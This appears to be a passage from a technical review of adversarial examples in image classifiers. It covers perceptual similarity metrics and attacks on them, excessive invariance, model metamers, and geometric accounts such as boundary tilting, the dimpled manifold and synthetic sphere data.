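d(x, x′) = Σ_l [1 / (H_l W_l)] × Σ_positions ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l − y′_l)‖²

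In each layer l, the network produces a list of features at each position in an H_l by W_l grid. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 (giving y_l and y′_l for the two images), subtracts one image's list from the other's at each position, and multiplies each difference by a weight from w_l. It then squares and adds the results, averages over the positions, and adds the averages from all the layers.

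For example, suppose two pictures have the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at a single position. The differences are 0.2 and −0.6. With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. If people hardly notice the second feature and its weight is 0.5, the distance falls to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

To set the weights and test the metric, Zhang and colleagues collected BAPPS, a set of 484,000 human judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. They made two altered versions of each patch, using changes such as blurring, shifting or compression, and asked people online which looked closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. Other questions used the output of real software, such as programs that sharpen or colour pictures.

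Five people judged each test question, and a metric's score was the share of them whose choice it matched. If four people chose one version, a metric that matched them scored 80 per cent. A person's expected score on that question would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, and the average human score over the whole test was 73.9 per cent. A metric that always matched the majority would beat that figure, although researchers sometimes call it the human ceiling.

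| Measure | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| SSIM | 63.1 |
| L2 | 63.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 |
| AlexNet features, without adjusted weights | 68.9 |
| LPIPS, depending on the version | 69.2 to 70.2 |
| People | 73.9 |

At predicting which images people find similar, L2 covers about 55 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the level at which people agree with each other, while LPIPS covers more than 80 per cent. SSIM did no better than L2, partly because the test included shifts and warps, which SSIM's designers didn't have in mind.

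Most of the improvement came from features that a network had learned for another purpose. Networks trained to solve picture puzzles without labels did about as well as classifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict important things about the world also learns roughly what looks similar to people.

People asked which version looks closer can decide for themselves what counts as close. As a check, the researchers showed other people two image patches for a second each and asked only whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on one task also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

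DreamSim is a newer metric that combines the features of three large transformers. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), its designers tuned it on NIGHTS, a collection of human choices between whole computer-generated pictures. These pictures differ in aspects such as pose, viewpoint, shape and number of objects. DreamSim matches people's choices 96.2 per cent of the time on NIGHTS, but only 73.1 per cent on BAPPS, where people also disagree more with each other.

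### Fooling the metrics

Researchers were using the distance between two images' network features to estimate how different the images look to people. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that an adversarial example can look nearly identical to the original to people, yet the network puts it in a completely different category. The features of the two images must therefore differ a lot, even though the images look alike.

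Sen and colleagues measured distances in the last layer of features of Inception V3, a standard ImageNet network. Just-noticeable red dots on the macaw moved the features by a median of 1.8, while a just-noticeable adversarial pattern moved them by 13.6. By this test, network features fitted people's judgements worse than any other measure. They may have done worse here than in LPIPS because Sen and colleagues included patterns designed to fool the network they used for measuring, while Zhang and colleagues used ordinary distortions and features from several layers.

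An attacker can also target a perceptual metric directly. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looks for changes that people can't see but that reverse a metric's ranking of which of two pictures is closer to a third. The changes often reversed the ranking while people's opinion stayed the same. Someone could use such changes to upload a copyrighted picture that an automatic search is less likely to match with the original.

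*R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS, on the grounds that metrics inherit their networks' sensitivity to attacks along with their good features. LipSim, from the same research group, uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input, measured in L2 distance, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small enough changes to the image.

Croce and colleagues started from CLIP, the network that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. For each training picture x, they searched for the small change δ that moved the embedding furthest, then trained the network to undo the move:

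minimise over φ: the average over all pictures of [ maximum over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² ]

Here φ_orig is the original CLIP image encoder and φ is the new one. The training has the same min-max structure as adversarial training for classifiers, but it needs no labels, because the target is the original network's embedding of the clean picture. Croce and colleagues then tuned this robust network on human choices from NIGHTS.

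The test changed each value in the reference picture by at most 4/255 to make the metric rate the wrong alternative as closer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each metric matched people's choices.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
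| Robust CLIP | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

A score below 50 per cent means that the attacker can make the metric choose wrongly more often than random guessing would. DreamSim was almost never correct under attack. Robust CLIP's accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points on NIGHTS, but it still chose wrongly 70 per cent of the time on BAPPS. The differences between BAPPS patches are often subtle, so a small change may be enough to alter the metric's choice.

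Before any tuning on human choices, the robust version of CLIP agreed with people on NIGHTS 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.2 per cent for ordinary CLIP. This is unusual because robust training usually makes a network less accurate on clean pictures. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that people don't use.

The test assumes that people's choices stay the same if no pixel value changes by more than 4/255, so it relies on an L∞ limit to judge metrics that are meant to improve on such limits. For the panda, people began to notice a change at about 4 brightness steps. The assumption is still plausible, because a change can be just visible without altering which of two pictures looks closer.

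Robust metrics could help filter pictures. Croce and colleagues built a detector for pornographic pictures that compares each new picture with 1,500 labelled ones and gives it the label of the closest one. With DreamSim as the metric, the detector caught 95.6 per cent of the explicit pictures, but only 5.4 per cent after an attack with changes of up to 8/255. With robust CLIP before tuning, it caught 92.2 per cent without the attack and 75 per cent with it. The attacker knew the network but not the 1,500 pictures, a realistic assumption for services that use public networks.

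Video offers another way to test a network's features. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, treat each frame as a point and measure how curved the path through these points is, using the angle between one step and the next. Earlier work had found that natural videos follow a straighter path in human perception than in pixel space. In ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the path through the features was more curved than the path through the pixels. Adversarial training made it straighter, in most cases straighter than the path through the pixels. This suggests that robust features resemble human perception in how they represent movement, as well as in which still pictures they place close together.

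### Limiting an attack by perceived distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replaced the Lp limit with a limit on the LPIPS distance, d. The attacker looks for the picture x′ that most increases the classifier's loss while keeping d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A classifier can then train on these pictures, as in ordinary adversarial training. In one version, the classifier being trained also supplies the features used to measure the distance.

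One study tested whether LPIPS was a reasonable substitute for human judgement by showing people pictures from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two of the attacks limited the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures. The others used L2, L∞, JPEG compression, small spatial distortions and changes of colour. Across all seven, LPIPS distance corresponded well to how easily people could see the change.

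The main benefit of using a perceptual distance is that a single limit can cover many kinds of change. An L∞ limit loose enough to allow a slight rotation of a photograph also allows almost anything else. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* reports that the defence by Laidlaw and colleagues generalised well to attacks it had not been trained on.

An LPIPS limit is harder to enforce than an L∞ limit. Clipping brings a picture back within an L∞ limit, but there is no such formula for LPIPS, and even measuring the distance requires running a network. LPIPS can also be attacked. The viewers did see pictures from attacks that searched within the LPIPS limit, which is reassuring, but those attacks were designed to fool a classifier. A search for the most conspicuous change with a small LPIPS distance could find one that viewers notice more.

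### Similar for what purpose?

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. Someone sorting by colour and someone sorting by shape would give different answers, and neither would be wrong, so no single distance can match both. The researchers used small patches partly to reduce this problem, since a patch often shows too little for people to judge it by its subject.

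Tuning a metric for one purpose can make it worse for another. When Croce and colleagues tuned robust CLIP on NIGHTS, its agreement with people's choices on that dataset rose from 90.6 to 95.3 per cent. But its accuracy at detecting explicit content in unaltered pictures fell from 92.2 to 85 per cent for explicit pictures and from 88.6 to 78.4 per cent for harmless ones. Viewpoint and the number of objects matter on NIGHTS, but they don't help much in judging whether a picture is explicit.

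The location of a change also matters, more in some pictures than in others. A few extra pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 by closing its gaps, while the same number in a corner would look like dirt. Sharif and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the change separately for each picture, but they know of no automatic way to choose the limit and recommend also testing altered pictures on people.

An Lp limit at least defines exactly which changes an experiment covers. The 46 per cent robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 applies to changes of up to 8 brightness steps in each pixel value. It doesn't show how the same network would label a photograph rotated by a few degrees.

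## Can images look different to people and the same to a network?

A classifier should give an object the same label under many changes, such as when a cat is in dim light or seen from the side. Researchers call this invariance. It becomes excessive when the network's output also stays the same under changes that people use to tell one object from another. In an invariance-based adversarial example, people see a different object but the network's output stays the same.

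### Swapping the picture behind the scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that makes such images easy to produce. Their network, a fully invertible RevNet, keeps all the information in a picture, whereas an ordinary classifier discards some at each step, so nobody can work backwards from its logits to the picture. The RevNet turns a picture of 150,528 numbers into 150,528 outputs, and each set of outputs belongs to exactly one picture. A thousand of the outputs are the logits for the ImageNet labels, and the other 149,528 don't affect the choice of label.

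To make an invariance-based example from a picture A and a picture B:

1. Run both pictures through the network.
2. Combine the logits of A with the unused outputs of B.
3. Run the network backwards on this combination.

The resulting picture looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A, so the network gives all 1,000 labels the same probabilities as it does for A. Jacobsen and colleagues could attach almost any content to any set of logits this way. Their network was a normal classifier for its time, and its top label was wrong for 29.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 28.7 per cent for the standard network VGG19. They got similar results with ResNet-152, which can't run backwards, by using gradients to search for a picture with nearly the same logits.

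Pictures with the same logits can look surprisingly different from one another. Many pictures share the same logits because a thousand numbers can't encode everything in a picture made of 150,528 numbers.

The same picture can count as either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting image. People see it as different from A, but the network's output is the same for both. It also looks much like B but gets a different label, as an ordinary adversarial example would, except that there is no limit on the size of the change.

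Later work suggests that these pictures are not isolated points. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that starts from one photograph and moves towards another, only in directions that leave the network's confidence unchanged. It ends at a picture that looks almost identical to the second photograph but gets the same confidence as the first. Confidence also stays nearly constant along the straight line between the first photograph and this final picture.

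### Why training permits it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once that probability is close to one, learning more about the object barely reduces the loss.

They express this in terms of information:

I(label; picture) = I(label; logits) + I(label; unused outputs | logits)

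The left side is the information the picture contains about its label. The right side is the label information in the logits, plus any that the unused outputs add. With ten equally common digits, identifying the label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the logits supply all 3.3 bits, the unused outputs add nothing, but they may still contain the same 3.3 bits in other features of the digit. Cross-entropy doesn't prevent this. On digits, a second classifier given only the unused outputs was more accurate than the logits. Swapping the unused outputs between pictures of different digits makes them conflict with the logits. The logits might indicate a 3 while the rest of the picture shows a 5, and people see the 5.

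Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the unused outputs, and the main network learns to make those predictions fail. After this training, swapping the unused outputs of two digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit.

They also tested the new loss on digits with a planted shortcut. In one version, a single added pixel revealed the label by its position during training, but the test images had no such pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the researchers shuffled the textures for the test. The table shows the error rate, in per cent, without the shortcut.

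| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

All three networks made almost no errors on the training digits. Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of almost 38 per cent, but that figure compares the new method with the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss cut errors by 22 percentage points in one test and 14 in the other, and many errors remained.

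### When the allowed distance is too large

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse, because the network learns to keep its label for changes within the limit, even those that turn the picture into something else. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often such changes exist for digits.

Their automatic method takes a digit and searches the training set for the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moves the original towards that example as far as the limit on changes allows. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of viewers agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, 21 of 100 attacks succeeded, and with a limit of 0.4, 37 did. Another version, which limited the number of changed pixels, succeeded 55 times and changed about 26 pixels on average.

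The researchers then showed the relabelled digits to several networks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each network agreed with people's new label.

| Network | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues (limit 0.3) | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 0 | 8 |

These percentages come from a few dozen pictures, but both robust networks did much worse than the undefended one. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's answer as well.

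A mathematical guarantee didn't stop one network from disagreeing with people. Other researchers had proved that this network would correctly label at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 per cent of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On 50 hand-altered digits, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The proof is valid, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the correct label.

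Choosing a better limit doesn't solve the problem if the distance doesn't match perception. Suppose the nearest picture that people would label differently is 5 units from a photograph, while a slightly rotated copy of the photograph is 12 units away. Any limit large enough to include the rotated copy also includes the different picture, so training teaches the network to give that picture the photograph's label. With a smaller limit, such as 4, the network could still mislabel the rotated copy.

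The conflict would disappear if we had a distance measure that always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. But such a measure would also let us label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing it is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

Training with a cautious limit of 0.2 also left a network more vulnerable to their digits at 0.3 and above than a network with no defence. Yet such networks do well on ordinary test digits, so the training data must contain features that survive large changes and still predict the label. One example is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue to an 8 in this collection but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against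 large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

The trade-off should also apply to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. They could not demonstrate the effect on ImageNet networks in 2020 because none resisted changes nearly that large.

### Metamers, stage by stage

In vision science, "metamers" are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their model metamers can show the stage at which a network begins to treat pictures differently than people do.

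To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced at a chosen stage of a network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image along the gradient until it produced nearly the same activations. Each stage receives only the output of the one before, so all later stages match too, including the final label, but earlier stages can differ. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random pictures' activations match each other, and if the network gave it the photograph's label.

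People then saw photographs and metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each. A network passed if people put its metamers in the same categories as the original photographs. The two didn't have to look identical, since people can see differences that don't affect what an object is. A network can pass without resembling human vision, because one that merely copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers. But failing shows that the network discards information people need to categorise the image.

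All ten standard networks in the first two experiments failed. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which still resembled the photographs, but recognition fell towards the later stages to near chance (about 6 per cent with 16 choices). Many metamers from the late stages looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The first five networks included three of the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain responses to pictures, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee human-like invariances.

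Networks that learned without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape.

People recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from networks with standard training, though still less often than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. But the improvement doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images produced metamers that were much easier to recognise.

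The search method could affect these results. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that different loss functions for generating matched images can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. Feather and colleagues tried several search procedures, and people recognized the resulting images poorly with all of them. Adding a preference for smooth pictures improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did.

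### Invariances peculiar to one network

If all networks were insensitive to the same changes in an image, they should correctly label each other's metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to all the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised.

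This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Changing something that every network must ignore to do the task, such as a cat's exact position, would not stop other networks from recognising the picture. This also helps explain the benefit of adversarial training. Other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often, so the training did not merely replace one set of peculiar invariances with another.

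Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested the idea by matching a picture to several networks at once. Their search cycled through the networks, taking ten steps for each, for 40,000 steps. With four ordinary convolutional networks, the late metamers stayed recognisable, unlike those from a single network, as one would expect if each network rules out some of the invariances specific to the others.

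Matching four networks also constrains the picture more, and that alone might make it look more like the original. But matching four ordinary transformers didn't produce recognisable late metamers, so the number of networks can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps those transformers share invariances that convolutional networks lack. Lukas and colleagues judged recognisability with other networks and image metrics, not human viewers.

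### Holding one score and changing everything else

A metamer matches all the activations at one stage. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), constrains only a single output, such as the logit for "cup". It searches for a picture that keeps this output close to its original value but is as far as possible from the original at a chosen stage. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into pictures.

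When the search moved away from the original in pixel values, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. At a middle stage it changed texture and colour, and at a late stage it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then classified pictures made from photographs of 12 kinds of object. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. People recognised more of the pictures made using a ResNet-50 with L2 adversarial training than those made using a standard one. With the adversarially trained network, recognition fell as the search moved from pixels to later stages, whereas with the standard network people did best on pictures from the late stage.

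Tausani and colleagues gave the same task to six other robust networks, whose results closely followed people's. The team also compared their own pictures with metamers of the same photographs. The table shows the six networks' average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 8.

| Source network | Stage | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 98.9 | 22.4 |
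| Standard | Middle | 88.3 | 25.6 |
| Standard | Late | 12.1 | 63.6 |
| L2-robust | Pixels | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| L2-robust | Middle | 98.5 | 85.7 |
| L2-robust | Late | 99.0 | 88.8 |

The opposite trends for the standard network don't contradict each other. A late metamer must match the photograph at the late stage, though its pixels can change, while a late Stretch-and-Squeeze picture must differ from the photograph at that stage. The closest counterpart to a late metamer is therefore a Stretch-and-Squeeze picture made to differ in pixel values, and recognition was poor for both.

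Tausani and colleagues conclude that L2 training doesn't make high-level invariances more recognisable. That seems too strong, since the robust network's late pictures still did better, at 88.8 against 63.6 per cent, although the gap was much smaller than for pixels. Networks with L-infinity training showed no such decline when other L-infinity-trained networks judged the pictures, but people didn't take part in that test. The image generator also tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so the method may miss the noise-like images that a search over raw pixels finds.

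### Human vision has metamers too

The human eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. People also miss differences between textures and between things at the edge of their vision. Having metamers is therefore not a fault in itself.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured how far a picture can change before people notice. Eight people fixed their eyes on a point while an original and an altered picture appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the side, each for a fifth of a second. They then said which of the two matched a third picture. A program adjusted the size of the alteration until they were right about 71 per cent of the time. For features from the first layer of a robust ResNet-50, this threshold size rose from 50.7 at 4 degrees to 70.8 at 12, on a scale specific to that layer, so people missed larger changes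 further from where they were looking.

Every search in this experiment began at the original image and followed a few directions taken from the network, so none could have found a distant image, such as static that one person's visual system treats as a dog. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people might have private invariances of this kind. Nobody can build the equivalent of a late metamer for a person, because that would require detailed access to the brain's responses. If someone could, the result might look like noise to everyone else, in which case private invariances would be a common property of recognition systems.

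Their main counterargument is that changes in training and design greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need so many of them. But this doesn't establish how many invariances people have. Reznik and colleagues found that people mostly agree with one another about pictures designed to divide robust networks, but nobody designed those pictures to divide people. Even if the objection is right, a late metamer is still a mismatch between the network and people, because the network's late stages respond to the noise almost exactly as they do to the photograph, while people can easily tell the two apart.

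## Do adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images?

Photographs fill only a thin region of image space, and a classifier trains only on photographs. Training therefore determines which side of a decision boundary the photographs fall on, but barely constrains where the boundary lies outside that region. According to the off-manifold account of adversarial examples, a small adversarial change moves an image just outside the region and across a part of the boundary that training left unconstrained.

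Suppose a sheet of paper floats level in a room, with cat photographs as dots on its left half and dog photographs as dots on its right. An upright card that cuts through the paper along the middle separates them perfectly. A cat 10 centimetres from the middle has to move 10 centimetres to cross the card. If the card tilts until it makes an angle of only 9 degrees with the paper, still cutting it along the same line, it passes just above the cats and just below the dogs. Every dot is still on the correct side, but that cat can now cross the card by moving 1.6 centimetres, almost straight up.

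### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and they worked out its effects for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. They compare each classifier with one that gives a picture the label of the closer class average. That reference classifier's boundary lies midway between the two averages, like the upright card. If the other classifier's boundary passes close to the midpoint between the averages, they measure the strength of its adversarial examples by the angle between the two boundaries.

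A large tilt need not cost much accuracy. Suppose the pictures follow a bell curve centred on the boundary, with variance v₁ along the paper and v₂ in the direction of the tilt. Tilting the boundary from angle a to angle b then changes the labels of this share of pictures:

share = (1/π) × [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) × tan b) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) × tan a)]

If v₂ is a millionth of v₁, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels. But it makes a picture's distance from the boundary 6.3 times shorter, because that distance shrinks with the cosine of the angle. Tilting the boundary to 89 degrees would make the distance 57 times shorter than at 9 degrees and still change less than 2 per cent of the labels. Accuracy on ordinary photographs would barely change.

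The formula shows that a classifier can tilt without losing accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. In a limited set of training pictures, cats and dogs will differ slightly by chance even in directions where pictures hardly vary, and a tilted boundary can fit those differences. In their experiments, a strong penalty on large weights brought the boundary close to the upright one, while a weak penalty let it tilt and produced the strongest adversarial examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks produced adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

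### More ways out than along

The sheet of paper in the drawing has only one direction at right angles to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the number of such directions matters. This number, the codimension, is the dimension of image space minus the dimension of the manifold. If ImageNet photographs vary in about 40 ways, as Pope and colleagues estimated, their codimension is about 150,500.

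A classifier that resists every change of length ε has to label correctly all pictures within ε of the manifold. These pictures form a tube around it, and the tube has as many dimensions as image space, however thin the manifold is. Adversarial training only covers balls of radius ε around the training pictures. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved an upper limit on the share of the tube that such balls can fill. For N training pictures on a flat two-dimensional sheet of area A, in a space of d dimensions, it comes to

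share ≤ (2π/d) × N × ε² / A

If 100 training pictures are evenly spaced in a ten-by-ten grid on a square sheet of area 1, balls of radius ε = 0.1 around them cover the entire sheet. In three dimensions, the upper limit on the share they fill of the tube, the region within ε of the sheet, is above 100 per cent, so it doesn't restrict how much they can fill. In 150,528 dimensions, the same 100 balls fill at most 0.004 per cent of the tube. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer surface, nearly 0.1 from the sheet, where each ball has narrowed almost to a point.

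A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training picture handles off-manifold images better, because the region it assigns to each training picture extends outwards from the manifold. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method guaranteed to be right only inside the balls around its training pictures needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many of them as the nearest-picture classifier, which is about 1,000 times as many when k is 20.

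The proof assumes that a network is wrong everywhere outside the balls, but real networks do better. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted many attacks on test pictures that weren't in the training set. The volume argument therefore shows that adversarial training doesn't guarantee correct classification between the training pictures, but not that it must fail there.

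### A dimpled sheet

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose how the boundary could end up so close to the photographs. They placed training points on a flat, level sheet halfway up a cube, coloured them red and blue in a chessboard pattern, and trained a small network to tell the colours apart. The network's boundary became an almost level surface close to the sheet, dipping just below the red squares and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the squares as one might expect.

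Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases, clinging and dimpling. In the clinging phase, the boundary starts in a random position. Where it passes well above the sheet, one colour is on the wrong side, so training pushes the boundary down at points of that colour and barely moves it at the others. Where it passes below, training pushes it up. Training therefore mostly moves the boundary towards the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends around the individual squares. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, but the same steepness lets an attacker change the label with a tiny vertical step.

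The model also explains why adversarial changes don't look like the target class. An attack that changes a classifier's label for a photograph from "cat" to "guacamole" doesn't add anything green, because it moves the image at right angles to the direction in which the guacamole photographs lie.

Nobody can draw an image classifier's boundary in the same way, so the evidence is less direct. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test photographs to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training began, so there was little clinging to observe.

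They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of k numbers and reconstructs it. Changing one of these numbers slightly moves the reconstructed picture in one direction along the manifold. They ran the same gradient attack without restriction, then only along these k directions, then only at right angles to them.

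Attacks at right angles to the manifold needed changes only 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the manifold needed much longer ones. On small pictures, the changes along the manifold often made visual sense, such as adding a loop to a 7 to make a 9, or shortening a plane's wings to make a bird. The table shows how many times longer these changes were than unrestricted ones. The last column gives √(n/k), the factor that Fawzi and colleagues derived for an attacker who can use only k random directions out of n.

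| Pictures | Manifold directions | Measured factor | Factor for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

For photographs, the two factors are fairly close. Attacks along the manifold are harder mostly because it has few directions, and attacks limited to any equally small set of directions would be about as hard. On digits, attacks along the manifold were easier than attacks along random directions. Adversarial changes lead off the manifold, as nearly all changes do. The experiment gives little support to the further claim that training makes the score especially steep at right angles to the manifold.

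The estimated manifold was also rough. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the original photographs, whereas an adversarial change of about 0.3 was enough to alter the label. The directions may still be about right, but the estimate can't show exactly where the manifold lies.

Another problem is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this fits poorly with the idea that the labels outside the thin region are accidents of training, since different networks should then have different accidents. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. In the cube, dimples can only go up or down, so those of two networks could easily match. With 150,000 outward directions, a shared manifold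 alone doesn't explain why the dimples would go in the same ones.

### Errors on the data surface

Researchers have to estimate where the manifold of real photographs lies. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using synthetic data whose manifold is known. In place of images, it uses random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centred on zero, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. A classifier only has to tell whether a point is 1 or 1.3 from the centre.

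They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after every step. This kept each altered point on its own sphere, so its correct label couldn't change.

The attack still found errors. The nearest error it found was, on average, 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples can't be off the manifold, because every point of the sphere belongs to the data.

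A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close to everything. After a rotation of the input, it puts a point z in the inner class if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the α's are numbers set by training. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 α's were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in 10 billion. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so numbers that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can shift the length into the directions with the wrong numbers. When Gilmer and colleagues gave this network a constant supply of new points instead of a fixed million, all 500 numbers came out right and no adversarial examples were left.

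They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With 1 per cent errors in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in a million only raises it to 0.21.

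The proof uses the known result that errors on a sphere are furthest from other points, on average, when they form a single round cap at one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches to within 0.10 of the equator. Nearly all the remaining surface also lies close to the equator, so most points are close to the cap. Sixty networks of three designs came close to the limit, which suggests that their errors were about as far from other points as their error rates allowed.

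Photographs don't seem to be like the spheres in this respect. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1 per cent of all digits that is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network made errors on 0.7 per cent of digits, but its nearest errors were on average only 1.3 away, so its error rate can't be forcing the errors to be so close. The spheres also vary in 499 of their 500 dimensions, whereas photographs vary in a small fraction of theirs. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack on the ReLU network found no errors.

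*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that does much better, even on the spheres, by comparing each new point with the training points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer. A new point with many neighbours about 1.41 away must therefore be on the inner sphere. With a modest amount of training data, this method makes almost no errors, with or without an attack. The limit still applies, but the error rate is so low that an attacker has few errors to find.

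### Two kinds of mistake

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found both on-manifold and off-manifold errors in the same networks. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a picture that could have come from the real data and still most likely has its original label, but that the classifier mislabels. The condition on the original label excludes changes that turn a 5 into a real 6.

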